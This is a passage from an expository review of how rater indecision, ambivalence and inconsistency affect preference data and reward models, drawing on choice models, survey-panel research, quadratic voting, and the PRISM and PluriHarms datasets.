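Someone who rates both sides 4 scores 4, and someone who rates both sides 1 scores 1. On a single scale from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour", both would probably choose the midpoint. Flanigan and Si cite the psychologists Cacioppo and Berntson, who argued in 1994 that positive and negative evaluations are not opposite ends of one scale.

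Evidence is mixed on whether ambivalent attitudes are less stable than others, as they might be if whichever side came to mind first decided the answer. Armitage and Conner (2000), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, found that ambivalent attitudes to a low-fat diet were about as stable over several months as others, though easier to change with a persuasive message. Craig, Martinez and Kane (2005), in *Ambivalence and Response Instability*, found less stable opinions among people who were ambivalent about abortion. An ambivalent person may keep giving the same answer until something draws her attention to the other side. Her consistency on a repeated question would then depend partly on what she had read in between.

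### Several priorities in one person

Flanigan and Si build a similar distinction into a model of choice. They assume that a person has several priorities, such as saving the most life-years and protecting children, each with its own weight. For a choice between a and b, the model adds up the weighted reasons for each option separately. Call the totals A and B. They determine which of three states she is in:

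- indifferent, if A + B is below a threshold t;
- in conflict, if A + B reaches t but |A − B| is less than k × (A + B);
- decided, otherwise.

The thresholds t and k set how strong and how one-sided her reasons must be before she has a clear answer. The table shows three imaginary raters, with both thresholds at 0.25. The last column gives the chance of picking a under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 10.

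| Rater | Reasons for a | Reasons for b | State | Chance of picking a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly cares | 0.05 | 0 | Indifferent | 62% |
| Torn | 0.50 | 0.45 | In conflict | 62% |
| Clear | 0.50 | 0.05 | Decided | 99% |

A forced choice shows only the difference between the two totals, which is 0.05 for both of the first two raters. If they answer as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, each gives the same answer to a repeated pair about 53% of the time, and a reward model fitted to their picks would not distinguish them. In σ(w·g/λ), the torn rater's stakes w may be very high, but the gap g is close to zero, so their product can still be small. If her reasons balanced exactly, she would pick each option half the time no matter how much she cared.

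The model doesn't show which of two people cares more, because it makes each person's weights add up to 1.

Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case of their model in which both thresholds are zero and the person can apply each priority to one decision at a time. With thresholds of zero, nobody in the model is ever indifferent or in conflict, and the model represents any hesitation as random variation between choosing one option and choosing the other.

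The other condition fails when someone cares about the overall pattern of decisions. Suppose a system will give out two identical gifts, one after the other, and each could go to Ada or Bo. A rater wants each of them to get one. If she has to say who should get the first gift without knowing who will get the second, her wish for them to share favours neither person. Her individual picks therefore reveal less as she cares more about sharing.

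Suppose she puts 90% of her weight on sharing and 10% on helping Ada, her sister. Only the second priority affects her picks, so the developer would conclude that the system should give Ada both gifts. By the rater's own standards, doing so would score 0.10 on a scale where fully satisfying both priorities scores 1, while giving each person one gift would score 0.95. No number of such pairwise questions would reveal the mistake, so the developer would have to ask her about whole sets of decisions.

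### What forcing an answer can cost

Flanigan and Si simulated people who had to choose even when they were indifferent or in conflict. Each person had five priorities, and the learning system assumed that their choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. The system then used its learned weights to choose among five candidates. The table shows how much worse its choices were than the best available, as a share of the difference between the best and worst.

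| How an undecided person answers | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important priority that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses were small because the learned weights usually pointed in roughly the right direction, but the weights themselves were off by 14–24% of the largest possible error. That matters if someone later reads them as a statement of what people value.

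A torn rater can be the least consistent person in a dataset if she tosses a coin, or the most consistent if she follows her top priority or picks the candidate most like herself. In the simulation, raters who picked candidates like themselves chose consistently even when torn, and they distorted the result the most.

### When people can ask for a coin toss

In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues gave some people the option of flipping a coin to decide who gets a kidney. In their first study, 62 people had this option and 60 others had to choose. Everyone answered the same 15 questions. The people who could flip a coin did so for 30% of their answers.

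Counting each coin toss as half a vote for each patient gives the less popular patients 23% of the votes, but they received only 17% from the people who had to choose. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have tossed a coin must have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had no coin. So they leaned toward that patient, even though they preferred not to decide.

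McElfresh and colleagues conclude that a coin toss doesn't always mean that the options are equivalent. The vote counts alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because people who found the patients nearly equal but leaned slightly toward one would produce the same pattern. The point is clearer in a simpler case, where two patients are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other four. People who must choose overwhelmingly pick the one who drinks less, but most would rather flip a coin if given the option.

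This resembles a small-improvement test, and the forced answers look as they would if people were otherwise indifferent between the patients and the extra drink decided their choice. But most people apparently don't think one drink should decide who gets a kidney. If 95% of forced picks favoured the lighter drinker, the Bradley–Terry model would put that patient ahead by 2.94, a large gap for a difference that most people would prefer to ignore.

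In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared five explanations of why people choose the coin. They fitted each one to individual participants' answers, alongside a standard choice model, a neural network and random choice. The table shows the share of people for whom each explanation fitted best.

| She wants to flip a coin when... | People offered a coin | People forced to choose |
|---|---|---|
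| the patients are about equally deserving | 27% | 20% |
| one patient is much more deserving | 10% | 23% |
| both patients are very deserving | 21% | 1% |
| neither patient is very deserving | 8% | 1% |
| neither patient is better in every respect | 0% | 2% |

No explanation fits everyone, and these shares are rough because the researchers fitted each model to only 20 answers per person. The third row is the most interesting for preference raters. Wanting to help both patients was a common reason to ask for the coin, but it almost disappears from the results when people have to choose. Either people choose differently when they can't ask for a coin, or the models wrongly describe how an undecided person picks.

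### Ties, conflict and a third button

Statisticians have long had versions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow ties. In the one that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a person picks a only if it leads by a clear enough margin:

P(picks a) = σ(gap − m) and P(picks b) = σ(−gap − m),

where m is the margin, and any remaining probability goes to a tie. If m is 1, a person who sees no gap picks each option 27% of the time and calls a tie 46% of the time. Davidson's version, from 1970, uses a different formula but also makes ties most likely when the gap is zero. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) applied models of this kind to language models in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. As Flanigan and Si note, they found that ignoring ties makes the learned reward less accurate.

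In these models, the chance of a tie depends only on the gap, so a rater who is torn and one who doesn't care are equally likely to report a tie. Flanigan and Si's formula for a conflicted answer looks almost the same, but its margin grows with the total strength of the reasons on both sides, so someone with strong reasons for both options needs one to be further ahead before she will choose.

They also simulated learning from people who could report indecision. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the learned weights fell below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for people who had to choose and did so exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Discarding the undecided answers raised the error to 0.34. A report of indecision is informative because it shows that the reasons on the two sides are nearly balanced,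 or that both are weak.

Asking people to say whether they were indifferent or in conflict made almost no difference to learning speed, so a single "can't decide" button may be enough if the developer only wants to estimate one rater's priorities. The distinction matters more under the welfare aim. If a rater doesn't mind which answer the system gives, the developer can choose based on other people's preferences without making her worse off. If she is torn, either answer may sacrifice something she cares about, and the developer might do better to look for a third answer that serves both of her priorities.

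The wording of the tie button could help to separate indifference from incomparability or ambivalence. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asks language models to choose which patient should get a kidney. One test lets them answer "Flip a coin", and another offers alternatives such as "Both patients deserve the kidney". A preference rater could similarly choose between "either answer is fine" and "each answer has something important that the other lacks".

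The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si point out that real people might press the button to avoid the effort of deciding. A developer could check for this by including some pairs in which one answer is clearly better. A rater who says she can't decide on those pairs may be saving effort, since someone who is torn only over difficult cases should find them easy. The gains could also be smaller with randomly chosen pairs, because Flanigan and Si's learning system picked each question to be as informative as possible.

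## Opinion panels: do people who care answer more stably?

People who are forced to choose can also answer a question they have never thought about. Political scientists have studied how often this happens by asking the same people the same questions over several years, in surveys called panels. They can also ask how much each issue matters to each person, which lets them test directly whether people who care more give steadier answers.

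### Thirteen people in twenty

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analysed a panel of American adults who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Judging from how members of Congress voted, Converse thought about 18 in 20 of them would have kept their positions. The panel's party loyalties were also much more stable than their views on any policy.

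People's answers in 1956 and 1958 predicted their 1960 answers equally well. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers would have predicted better. Converse proposed that some people have firm opinions and never change them, while the rest have no opinion and answer at random each time. This model fitted almost perfectly on a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions somewhat less well, and he attributed this to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

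People who answer at random can look steady by chance. Suppose 30% of people have firm opinions and the rest toss a coin. Then 65% will take the same side twice, as in Converse's typical case, and 47.5% will take the same side three times. More than a third of that 47.5% will be coin-tossers. Converse noted that an analyst can estimate how many coin-tossers there are but can't identify them.

Converse called the people with firm opinions on an issue its "issue public". Someone could belong to the issue public for race policy but not for foreign aid. To test this, Converse searched the interviews for people who had raised a subject unprompted. Their answers on that subject were much steadier, almost as stable as party loyalty. This suggests that people who care are more consistent, but people who raise a subject unprompted probably also know more about it. Converse blamed instability on a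 lack of information "or at least of interest".

Firm opinions were partly a trait of the person. In Converse's study of eight issues, the number of people who belonged to all eight issue publics was more than five times what chance would predict, and so was the number who belonged to none. *Cognitive style and the survey response* reports that people less inclined to evaluate things gave more uninformative answers across several surveys. A rater may therefore answer consistently on a topic because she readily forms opinions about everything, rather than because the topic matters to her.

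### Vague opinions or vague questions?

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data to vague questions. People may have stable opinions but be unsure how a question or its answer options apply to them.

A simple version of the correction for this kind of error treats each answer as a true opinion plus a random error. Errors in separate interviews are unrelated, so

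observed correlation = reliability × correlation between true opinions,

where reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true opinions. If answers two years apart have a correlation of 0.45 and the reliability is 0.5, the true opinions have a correlation of 0.9.

An analyst can estimate the reliability from three interviews because changes in true opinions build up over time, while random error lowers the correlation by the same proportion whether the interviews are two or four years apart. If the correlation is 0.45 over each two-year gap and 0.405 over the full four years, the reliability is 0.45 × 0.45 / 0.405 = 0.5.

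This correction reverses Converse's conclusion when applied to the pattern he found. If 65% of people take the same side in any two interviews, however far apart, and the public is evenly split, the correlation between interviews is 0.30. The estimated reliability is then 0.30 × 0.30 / 0.30 = 0.30, and the correlation between true opinions is 0.30 / 0.30 = 1, which would mean that nobody's opinion changed.

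The table compares the two explanations, counting only which side people took.

| | 30% have firm opinions and 70% toss a coin | Everyone gives their true opinion 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same side in two interviews | 65% | 65% |
| Same side in three interviews | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Same side in four interviews | 39% | 36% |

Three interviews aren't enough to tell the explanations apart, and even a fourth produces only a small difference. Hill and Kriesi analysed four-wave panels in 2001, and their results favoured Converse's explanation.

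If raters who often change their answers have no opinion, their labels add only noise. If the question is vague, their opinions are as real as anyone's, and the developer should write a clearer question instead of giving those raters less weight. Zaller and Feldman (1992) offer a third explanation, that people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind.

### Importance, knowledge and party

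Krosnick tested the role of caring more directly, using surveys that asked people how important each issue was to them personally. *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?* (Dias, 2025) summarises this work. In 1988 and 1990, Krosnick reported that opinions were more stable on issues people considered important. But when Leeper examined a wider range of panels in 2014, the relationship was small and statistically unreliable.

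Knowing where the parties stand is much more strongly linked to stability. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, used American and British panels that asked people where they stood on each issue and where the parties or candidates stood. They counted someone as knowing the positions on an issue if she placed the left-wing party or candidate to the left of the right-wing one in both interviews.

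They also averaged each person's answers to several questions to reduce random error. In a panel from 1972 and 1976, using four economic questions instead of one raised the correlation over time from 0.43 to 0.61. But the correlation was only 0.36 for people who placed the candidates wrongly on all four issues, compared with 0.88 for people who placed them correctly on all four. Across six such comparisons, the two groups' correlations averaged 0.34 and 0.82. This suggests that vague questions were not the main cause of instability, because they should have made both groups unstable, and averaging should have helped both.

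General knowledge of politics made less difference, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Static stability and evolving constraint*, for example, reports that preferences were surprisingly stable in panels from three periods, among both more and less sophisticated people. A person can be well informed about politics without knowing where the parties stand on a particular issue.

Freeder and colleagues also compared each person's answers on different issues. The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if she knew the parties' positions on it. Differences between people in age or attentiveness can't explain this, since each person is compared with herself. The effect doubled when the researchers counted only knowledge of positions that the person agreed with. On most issues, people who knew their party's position but disagreed with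 it had very unstable views. The exceptions included abortion and legalising marijuana, where people could disagree with their party and still have stable views.

The result also depends somewhat on how one measures stability. In *Party Placement Knowledge and the Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, a dissertation that includes the same study, Turney (2021) points out that people often pick the midpoint of a scale because they have no opinion, yet someone who always picks it looks perfectly stable if the analyst measures how far her answers move. Still, the link with knowledge held for all three measures of stability the researchers tried.

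None of these studies shows how much an issue's importance to people explains the stability of their answers after accounting for knowledge. Freeder and colleagues did not measure importance, and they leave open whether knowledge makes opinions more stable or people who care about an issue learn where the parties stand. Their measures of general and party knowledge together explained only about 7% of the variation in whether someone stayed on the same side of a single question, and 15% when they combined several questions. Importance could explain some of the remaining variation, as could luck and other factors, but given Leeper's result, importance probably explains little of it.

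Even a study that measured both caring and knowledge would be hard to interpret. If caring leads people to learn about an issue, and learning makes their answers steadier, an analysis that holds knowledge fixed will miss that part of caring's effect. The same problem could arise with preference raters. A patient may care a lot about which of two medical answers is better but be unable to judge, while a doctor with less at stake answers consistently.

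Dias used German and Dutch panels with more than 22,000 people to test whether opinions are more stable when they fit a person's basic values, such as concern for others. In the Dutch panel, people stayed on the same side from one interview to the next 84% of the time when the opinion fitted their values and 71% when it didn't. But agreement with one's party predicted stability much better. Among Germans who agreed with their party, opinions that fitted their values were only 2.3 percentage points more stable than opinions that didn't.

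A rater could be consistent for a similar reason if she has learned which kind of answer the company wants. Two raters who have memorised the same guidelines may be equally consistent even if only one of them cares about the outcome.

How much people care may matter more when something pushes them to change their answers. Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, measured how important issues were to people in one survey, then told them in a second survey what party leaders thought. The leaders' influence on people depended on how important the issue had been to them in the first survey. Repeating a question without such pressure could miss this difference.

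### Buying votes on a budget

Stability is a poor guide to how much people care, and asking them directly has problems too. People give up nothing by rating an issue "extremely important", so they can say it about everything. Many also give the strongest answer because their party expects it.

Quadratic voting makes people choose between proposals by giving each person a budget of credits to buy votes for or against them. The cost in credits is the square of the number of votes on a proposal, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Posner and Weyl (2018) developed the version for surveys.

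The square keeps people from putting everything on their favourite issue. If every vote cost 10 credits and each extra vote were worth the same to her, a person with 100 credits would buy ten votes on whichever issue mattered most. With quadratic prices, the eighth vote on an issue costs 15 credits, while the first vote on another costs 1. If u₁ to u₁₀ are how much she cares about each of ten issues, the best she can do with 100 credits is to buy

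votes on issue k = 10 × u_k / √(u₁² + u₂² + … + u₁₀²).

Her votes are then proportional to how much she cares. For example, someone who cares about four issues in the ratio 8:5:3:1, and not at all about the other six, can buy 8, 5, 3 and 1 votes for 99 credits.

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, compared this method with ordinary questions in a survey of 3,551 Americans. They randomly assigned each person to one of three ways of giving opinions on ten policies:

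- a rating scale from "oppose a great deal" to "favor a great deal";
- the same scale, followed by a question about how important the issue was to the person;
- quadratic voting with 100 credits.

The researchers then gave people chances to act on their opinions in ways that took money or effort. Everyone had entered a lottery for $100 and could promise part of any winnings to a group that campaigned for or against gun control or immigration. (Rules against spending tax-exempt research funds on politics later stopped the researchers from making the donations, so the winners kept all the money.) Four months later, some participants could write to senators about abortion and the minimum wage. They could also change a gift to another participant after learning which causes that person had supported.

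For each method, Cavaillé and colleagues measured the gap in behaviour between people who gave the lowest and highest answers. On the two donation decisions, the gap was clearly larger with quadratic votes than with ordinary ratings. On all four later outcomes, it was at least twice as large with quadratic votes, though those estimates were less precise. Adding the importance question widened the gap by at most half on the later outcomes, and the researchers could not distinguish the improvement from chance on any of the six measures. They also could not rule out that quadratic voting and the importance question did equally well on the later outcomes.

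This comparison may exaggerate the advantage of voting, because it depends on how widely people's answers are spread. Suppose votes and ratings both correlate at 0.3 with donations, but most people cast only a few votes, so votes are spread half as widely across their scale. The difference in predicted donations between the two ends of the scale would then be twice as large for votes, even though both methods predicted each person's donation equally well. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that noise increased along with the signal.

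Other evidence suggests that the votes reflect what people have at stake. On the rating scale, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women and men. With quadratic voting, women made up a larger share of the people who cast more votes for equal pay. People who had young children, or planned to have children, cast more votes for parental leave. In the notation σ(w·g/λ), the votes reflected differences in w that the ratings largely did not.

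### Votes for chatbot answers

A developer could use quadratic voting by giving a rater 100 credits to spend across ten pairs of answers. The rater would spend more on the pairs where the choice matters most to her. This refines the fixed budget that Whitfill and Slocum suggest, and it would separate a trivial but obvious correction from an important one. In the survey, quadratic voting took about as long as asking about importance, apart from a 90-second video explaining the votes. But the researchers lost 10% of responses with quadratic voting, compared with 4% for the other methods. Some raters may also find the task too demanding and follow an easy rule instead, such as spreading their credits evenly.

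Raters would have to read all ten pairs before spending their credits, and the number of votes each pair got would depend on the other pairs in the batch. A developer could give everyone the same batch or include a few reference pairs in every batch. Raters could also vote on broad priorities, such as accuracy or privacy, instead of individual pairs.

None of this would put different raters on a common scale. The table shows how three imaginary raters would vote if they followed the formula. It gives how much each one cares in the same unit, which no developer could observe.

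| Rater | How much she cares about pair A | How much she cares about the other nine pairs | Votes on pair A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 8 | 5, 3 and 1 for three pairs, 0 for the rest | 8 |
| Ella | 0.8 | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for three pairs, 0 for the rest | 8 |
| Fay | 8 | 8 for each | 3 |

Dana cares ten times as much as Ella about everything, but they cast the same votes because they have the same budget. Fay cares as much as Dana about pair A but gives it fewer votes because she also cares about every other pair. Cavaillé and colleagues likewise caution that two people who each spend 9 credits on a proposal may not care about it equally, and note that people also differ in what they mean by "extremely important".

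Costly behaviour doesn't provide a common scale either, because a dollar matters more to some people than to others. A developer could still give every rater the same budget, based on a judgment about fairness made in advance. The votes would then show how each person wants to use an equal share of influence.

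## Re-rated chatbot answers and harm judgments: what removing inconsistent raters changes

A developer who doesn't want to ask raters new kinds of questions could instead remove raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues examined what this would change in two public datasets. They draw on Converse's idea that people often answer without having an opinion, and argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine raters' answers.

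### Two sets of scores

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. The participants came from 75 countries and chose their own topics, including personal and controversial ones. Up to four models answered a participant's first message, and she rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100, which she couldn't see. Her highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving her two versions of each later reply to rate.

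Kirk and colleagues used a slider partly so people could show how strongly they preferred an answer. They warn that scoring answers takes more thought than picking one, which adds noise, and that scores are harder to compare between people.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people in the United States to each rate how harmful the same 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather, and the example for 100 was one about trafficking children. A language model had written 11 versions of each of several thousand original requests, ranging from benign to clearly harmful. Li and colleagues chose the 150 requests mostly from the middle of that range, where people were likely to disagree, and used at most two versions of any original.

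### How often the scores conflicted

Ghafouri and colleagues used software that compares meanings to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 out of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

These figures don't measure how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers, so in the other 71 the rater may have liked one answer better. An appendix reports a wider search of PRISM, in which 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. The total comes to about 30 pairs per rater, but each rater wrote fewer than 20 messages, so most of the pairs were almost certainly different answers to the same message, which a rater may have good reason to score differently.

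The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% comes from just seven pairs of requests. In four of them, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request to be more harmful than the other. A rater who scored that request more than 15 points higher agreed with their judgment but was still counted as inconsistent. The results in their appendix imply that this happened in about 106 of the 240 pairs counted as inconsistent.

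A single researcher judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent. On those pairs, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0. But the raters may not have agreed that the requests were equivalent. On average, they scored one of the reactor requests, which mentioned ignoring alarms, 15 points higher than the other.

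### Sorting 44 contradictions

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked more closely at 44 PRISM cases in which a person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same model, to the same message. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". The researchers sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | Typical case | Number |
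|---|---|---|
| No opinion | A greeting, with nothing to have a preference about | 25 (57%) |
| Opinion formed on the spot | A neutral answer that could seem balanced or evasive | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement problem | A high score for an answer that only repeated the question | 4 (9%) |
| Real but unsettled opinion | An answer agreeing with a political statement | 1 (2%) |

The sorting depended heavily on judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues coded five features of each case, including the type of message, the quality of the answer and whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about it, then interpreted these features to choose a category, without a fixed formula. They assigned "no opinion" to all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges, seven of the eight factual questions and none of the other 18 cases. This pattern largely reflects how they assigned the categories,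 though they cite it as support for them. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that they can't observe what raters were thinking.

A rater could also have an opinion about a greeting and give it different scores at different times. She might give it 100 because nothing is wrong with it, or 50 because nothing about it is special, and still prefer it to a rude reply every time. Her score may also depend on which other answers are on the screen.

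In some of the 44 cases, the rater may have scored two identical replies shown side by side, rather than the same reply at different times. PRISM showed two versions of each later reply, and a model can produce the same text twice. Several of the published examples are replies to remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." A person is unlikely to type this on two occasions and get exactly the same reply. If the two copies were side by side, scores of 100 and 50 suggest that the rater wasn't paying attention.

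The 44 cases can't show how common such contradictions are either, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases in which the scores differed.

### Why stricter raters look more consistent

The study's central finding uses a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't involve repeated items. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five requests, they calculated

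inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected for the same number of her scores chosen at random.

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of stable views. The half of raters with lower ratios scored harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and raters' ratios correlated with their average harm scores at −0.65.

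But the ratio doesn't show whether someone would give the same scores again. Suppose a theme contains five requests involving children, ranging from mild to serious. One rater gives them all about 95 because they involve children. Another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and would give the same scores tomorrow. The first rater gets a low ratio and the second a high one. Telling the requests apart would improve the second rater's score on Weiss and Shanteau's index of expertise, but it counts against her on this ratio. The finding may therefore mean only that people who judge requests by their topic are stricter than people who judge them by their details.

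Another possible explanation is that people who score near the top of the scale have less room to vary. The ratio partly corrects for this by comparing each person's scores with her own overall spread. If she compresses all her scores into half the range, both variances fall to a quarter and the ratio stays the same. But the upper limit compresses only the scores near it. The table shows two imaginary raters who see the same amount of harm in ten requests. The strict rater adds 30 points to every score and the lenient rater subtracts 30, with all scores kept between 0 and 100.

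| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for five serious requests | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 |
| Scores for five mild requests | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 |
| Inconsistency ratio, serious theme | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Inconsistency ratio, mild theme | 0.37 | 0.04 |

On the serious theme, the strict rater looks four times as consistent as the lenient one, although neither rater's scores contain any noise. On the mild theme, the lenient rater looks more consistent because her scores bunch at 0. The limits of the scale could therefore produce the reported pattern if serious themes dominate the average. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a separate test of this, but they could check whether the correlation between strictness and consistency reverses on mild themes.

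Careless scoring is less likely to explain the full difference. Someone who moved the slider at random would average about 50. The average score was 55 on the 14 requests that Ghafouri and colleagues give figures for, so random scoring would lower a person's average by only about 5 points, unless those requests are unusual. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but they don't give separate results for that group.

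### What removing them would change

Removing the less consistent half of the raters would raise the overall average rating by 6.6 points, which is half the 13.2-point difference between the two halves. The study's abstract incorrectly gives the shift as more than 13 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small panels to see how removing inconsistent raters would affect verdicts. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority verdict, using a score of 50 as the cutoff for "harmful". They report that removing inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests, but their appendix shows a smaller effect. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% figure probably comes from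 adding these two counts, which gives 28 requests, or 18.7%.

Some verdicts would change whichever raters a developer removed. If the share of people calling a request harmful were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, removing a random half of the raters would flip the majority on about 4% of requests. The figure would probably be higher for PluriHarms, because it contains many borderline requests. The study doesn't compare its results with removing raters at random, so it is unclear how many of the 17 changes are due to removing inconsistent raters in particular.

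The results also don't show that the new verdicts are better. Under the estimation aim, the developer needs evidence that the remaining raters are more accurate. Under the welfare aim, removing the lenient raters takes away their say in the verdicts.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' traits predicted almost none of the differences in the inconsistency ratio. The traits they tested included age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures. In their model, lasting differences between people account for about 11% of the remaining variation, and differences between themes account for about half. A rater may therefore look inconsistent on one theme but not on another.

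Li and colleagues found that raters' traits also explained only about 2% of the variation in harm scores. People who had experienced more toxic content online gave higher scores, and more educated people gave lower ones. Removing inconsistent raters would therefore probably leave a stricter group with much the same mix of ages and education levels, so a developer who checked only demographics could miss the change.

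Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would improve a trained reward model, and they call this an open question. For routine work, they suggest repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but too few to set precise weights. A rater who repeats her choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats.

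### Keeping the raters and dropping close comparisons

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed comparisons instead of people. Its ten returning participants were more likely to prefer the same answer again if they had first called it "much better" (73.9%) than if they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%). These rates imply log-odds of 1.70 and 0.88. The first is about twice the second, as expected if people choose more consistently when they have a stronger preference. But a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six, even if all 75 comparisons were independent.

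Of the 673 judgments in the full dataset in which a participant preferred one answer, the researchers kept the 291 marked "much better" for their reward model. This approach doesn't remove anyone merely for finding some comparisons close, but it gives more influence to people who often chose "much better", and they may just use the phrase more freely than others.

The resulting model predicted 72.8% of these choices correctly, which the study describes as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate. There may be more room for improvement than this suggests. If a participant picks her favourite 85% of the time on every pair, which would produce about that repeat rate, a model that always predicts her favourite will be right 85% of the time. Her two answers match less often because either could be a slip. If she is instead certain about some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, no model could beat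 73.9%. The highest possible accuracy is therefore between 74% and 85%, depending on how her uncertainty is spread across pairs.

### Correcting each rater's scale

A developer can also keep every rater and correct for how each one uses the scale. *PEBS* does this by modelling each person's score as

score = α × reward + β + error,

where the reward is the output of a reward model trained on everyone's preferences. The offset β is the score this rater would give to an answer with a reward of 0. The slope α is how many points her score rises for each extra unit of reward.

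Many people have rated too few answers for a precise estimate, so the method moves each person's slope towards the average:

adjusted slope = ω × her own slope + (1 − ω) × average slope, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of true slopes across people, and V is the sampling variance of her estimated slope. If the two are equal, her adjusted slope is halfway between her own estimate and the average. The method adjusts offsets the same way.

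On PRISM, using the same slope and offset for everyone gave a typical prediction error of 25.5 points. Fitting each person separately reduced it to 23.7, and *PEBS* reduced it to 23.3, 8.58% below the shared fit. On PluriHarms, *PEBS* improved on the shared fit by 9.66%. Most of the PRISM gain came from correcting the offsets, which reflect how generously each person scores overall. Correcting them alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slopes, which reflect how steeply a person's scores rise with the reward, reduced it by 0.74%.

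The correction made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Accuracy at predicting which of two answers a person prefers stayed at 68.3%, because the correction is a straight line with a positive slope, which keeps the two answers in the same order.

A steep slope doesn't necessarily mean that a rater cares a lot, because "Terrible" and "Perfect" describe the answer rather than how much it matters to her. Someone with a lot at stake and someone with very little could both call the same answer perfect. A rater's slope also depends on how much of the slider she uses and how well her tastes match the shared reward. If she cares deeply about something the reward model ignores, her slope may be close to zero.

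The slope doesn't measure consistency either. Random errors in a person's scores make her slope in *PEBS* harder to estimate but don't flatten it on average, whereas noisier choices in the Bradley–Terry model produce smaller estimated reward gaps. The table shows two imaginary raters scoring two answers whose rewards differ by one unit.

| Rater | Slope, in points | Typical random error in each score, in points | Chance of scoring the better answer higher |
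|---|---|---|---|
| Gia | 5 | 2 | 96% |
| Hana | 20 | 20 | 76% |

Gia keeps her scores close together but places them carefully, while Hana uses more of the slider and places hers less precisely. A developer who used slopes as weights would give Hana four times Gia's influence, even though Gia identifies the better answer more reliably and may care just as much.

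## Reward models that estimate a reliability number for each rater

*PEBS* corrects for how each rater uses a scoring slider. When raters only pick the better of two answers, a developer can instead estimate a consistency parameter β for each rater along with the reward. All raters share one reward, and β sets how closely each rater's picks follow it. This works well when everyone is judging the same thing and some raters are careless. When raters want different things, someone who consistently holds a minority view can end up with a zero or negative β.

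### Estimating reliability without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates clinicians' error rates when they record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the true answer. The method first guesses the true answer for each patient, such as the most common one. It compares each clinician's records with these guesses to estimate her error rates, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A clinician's estimated error rate therefore depends on how often she departs from answers that the other clinicians largely determine.

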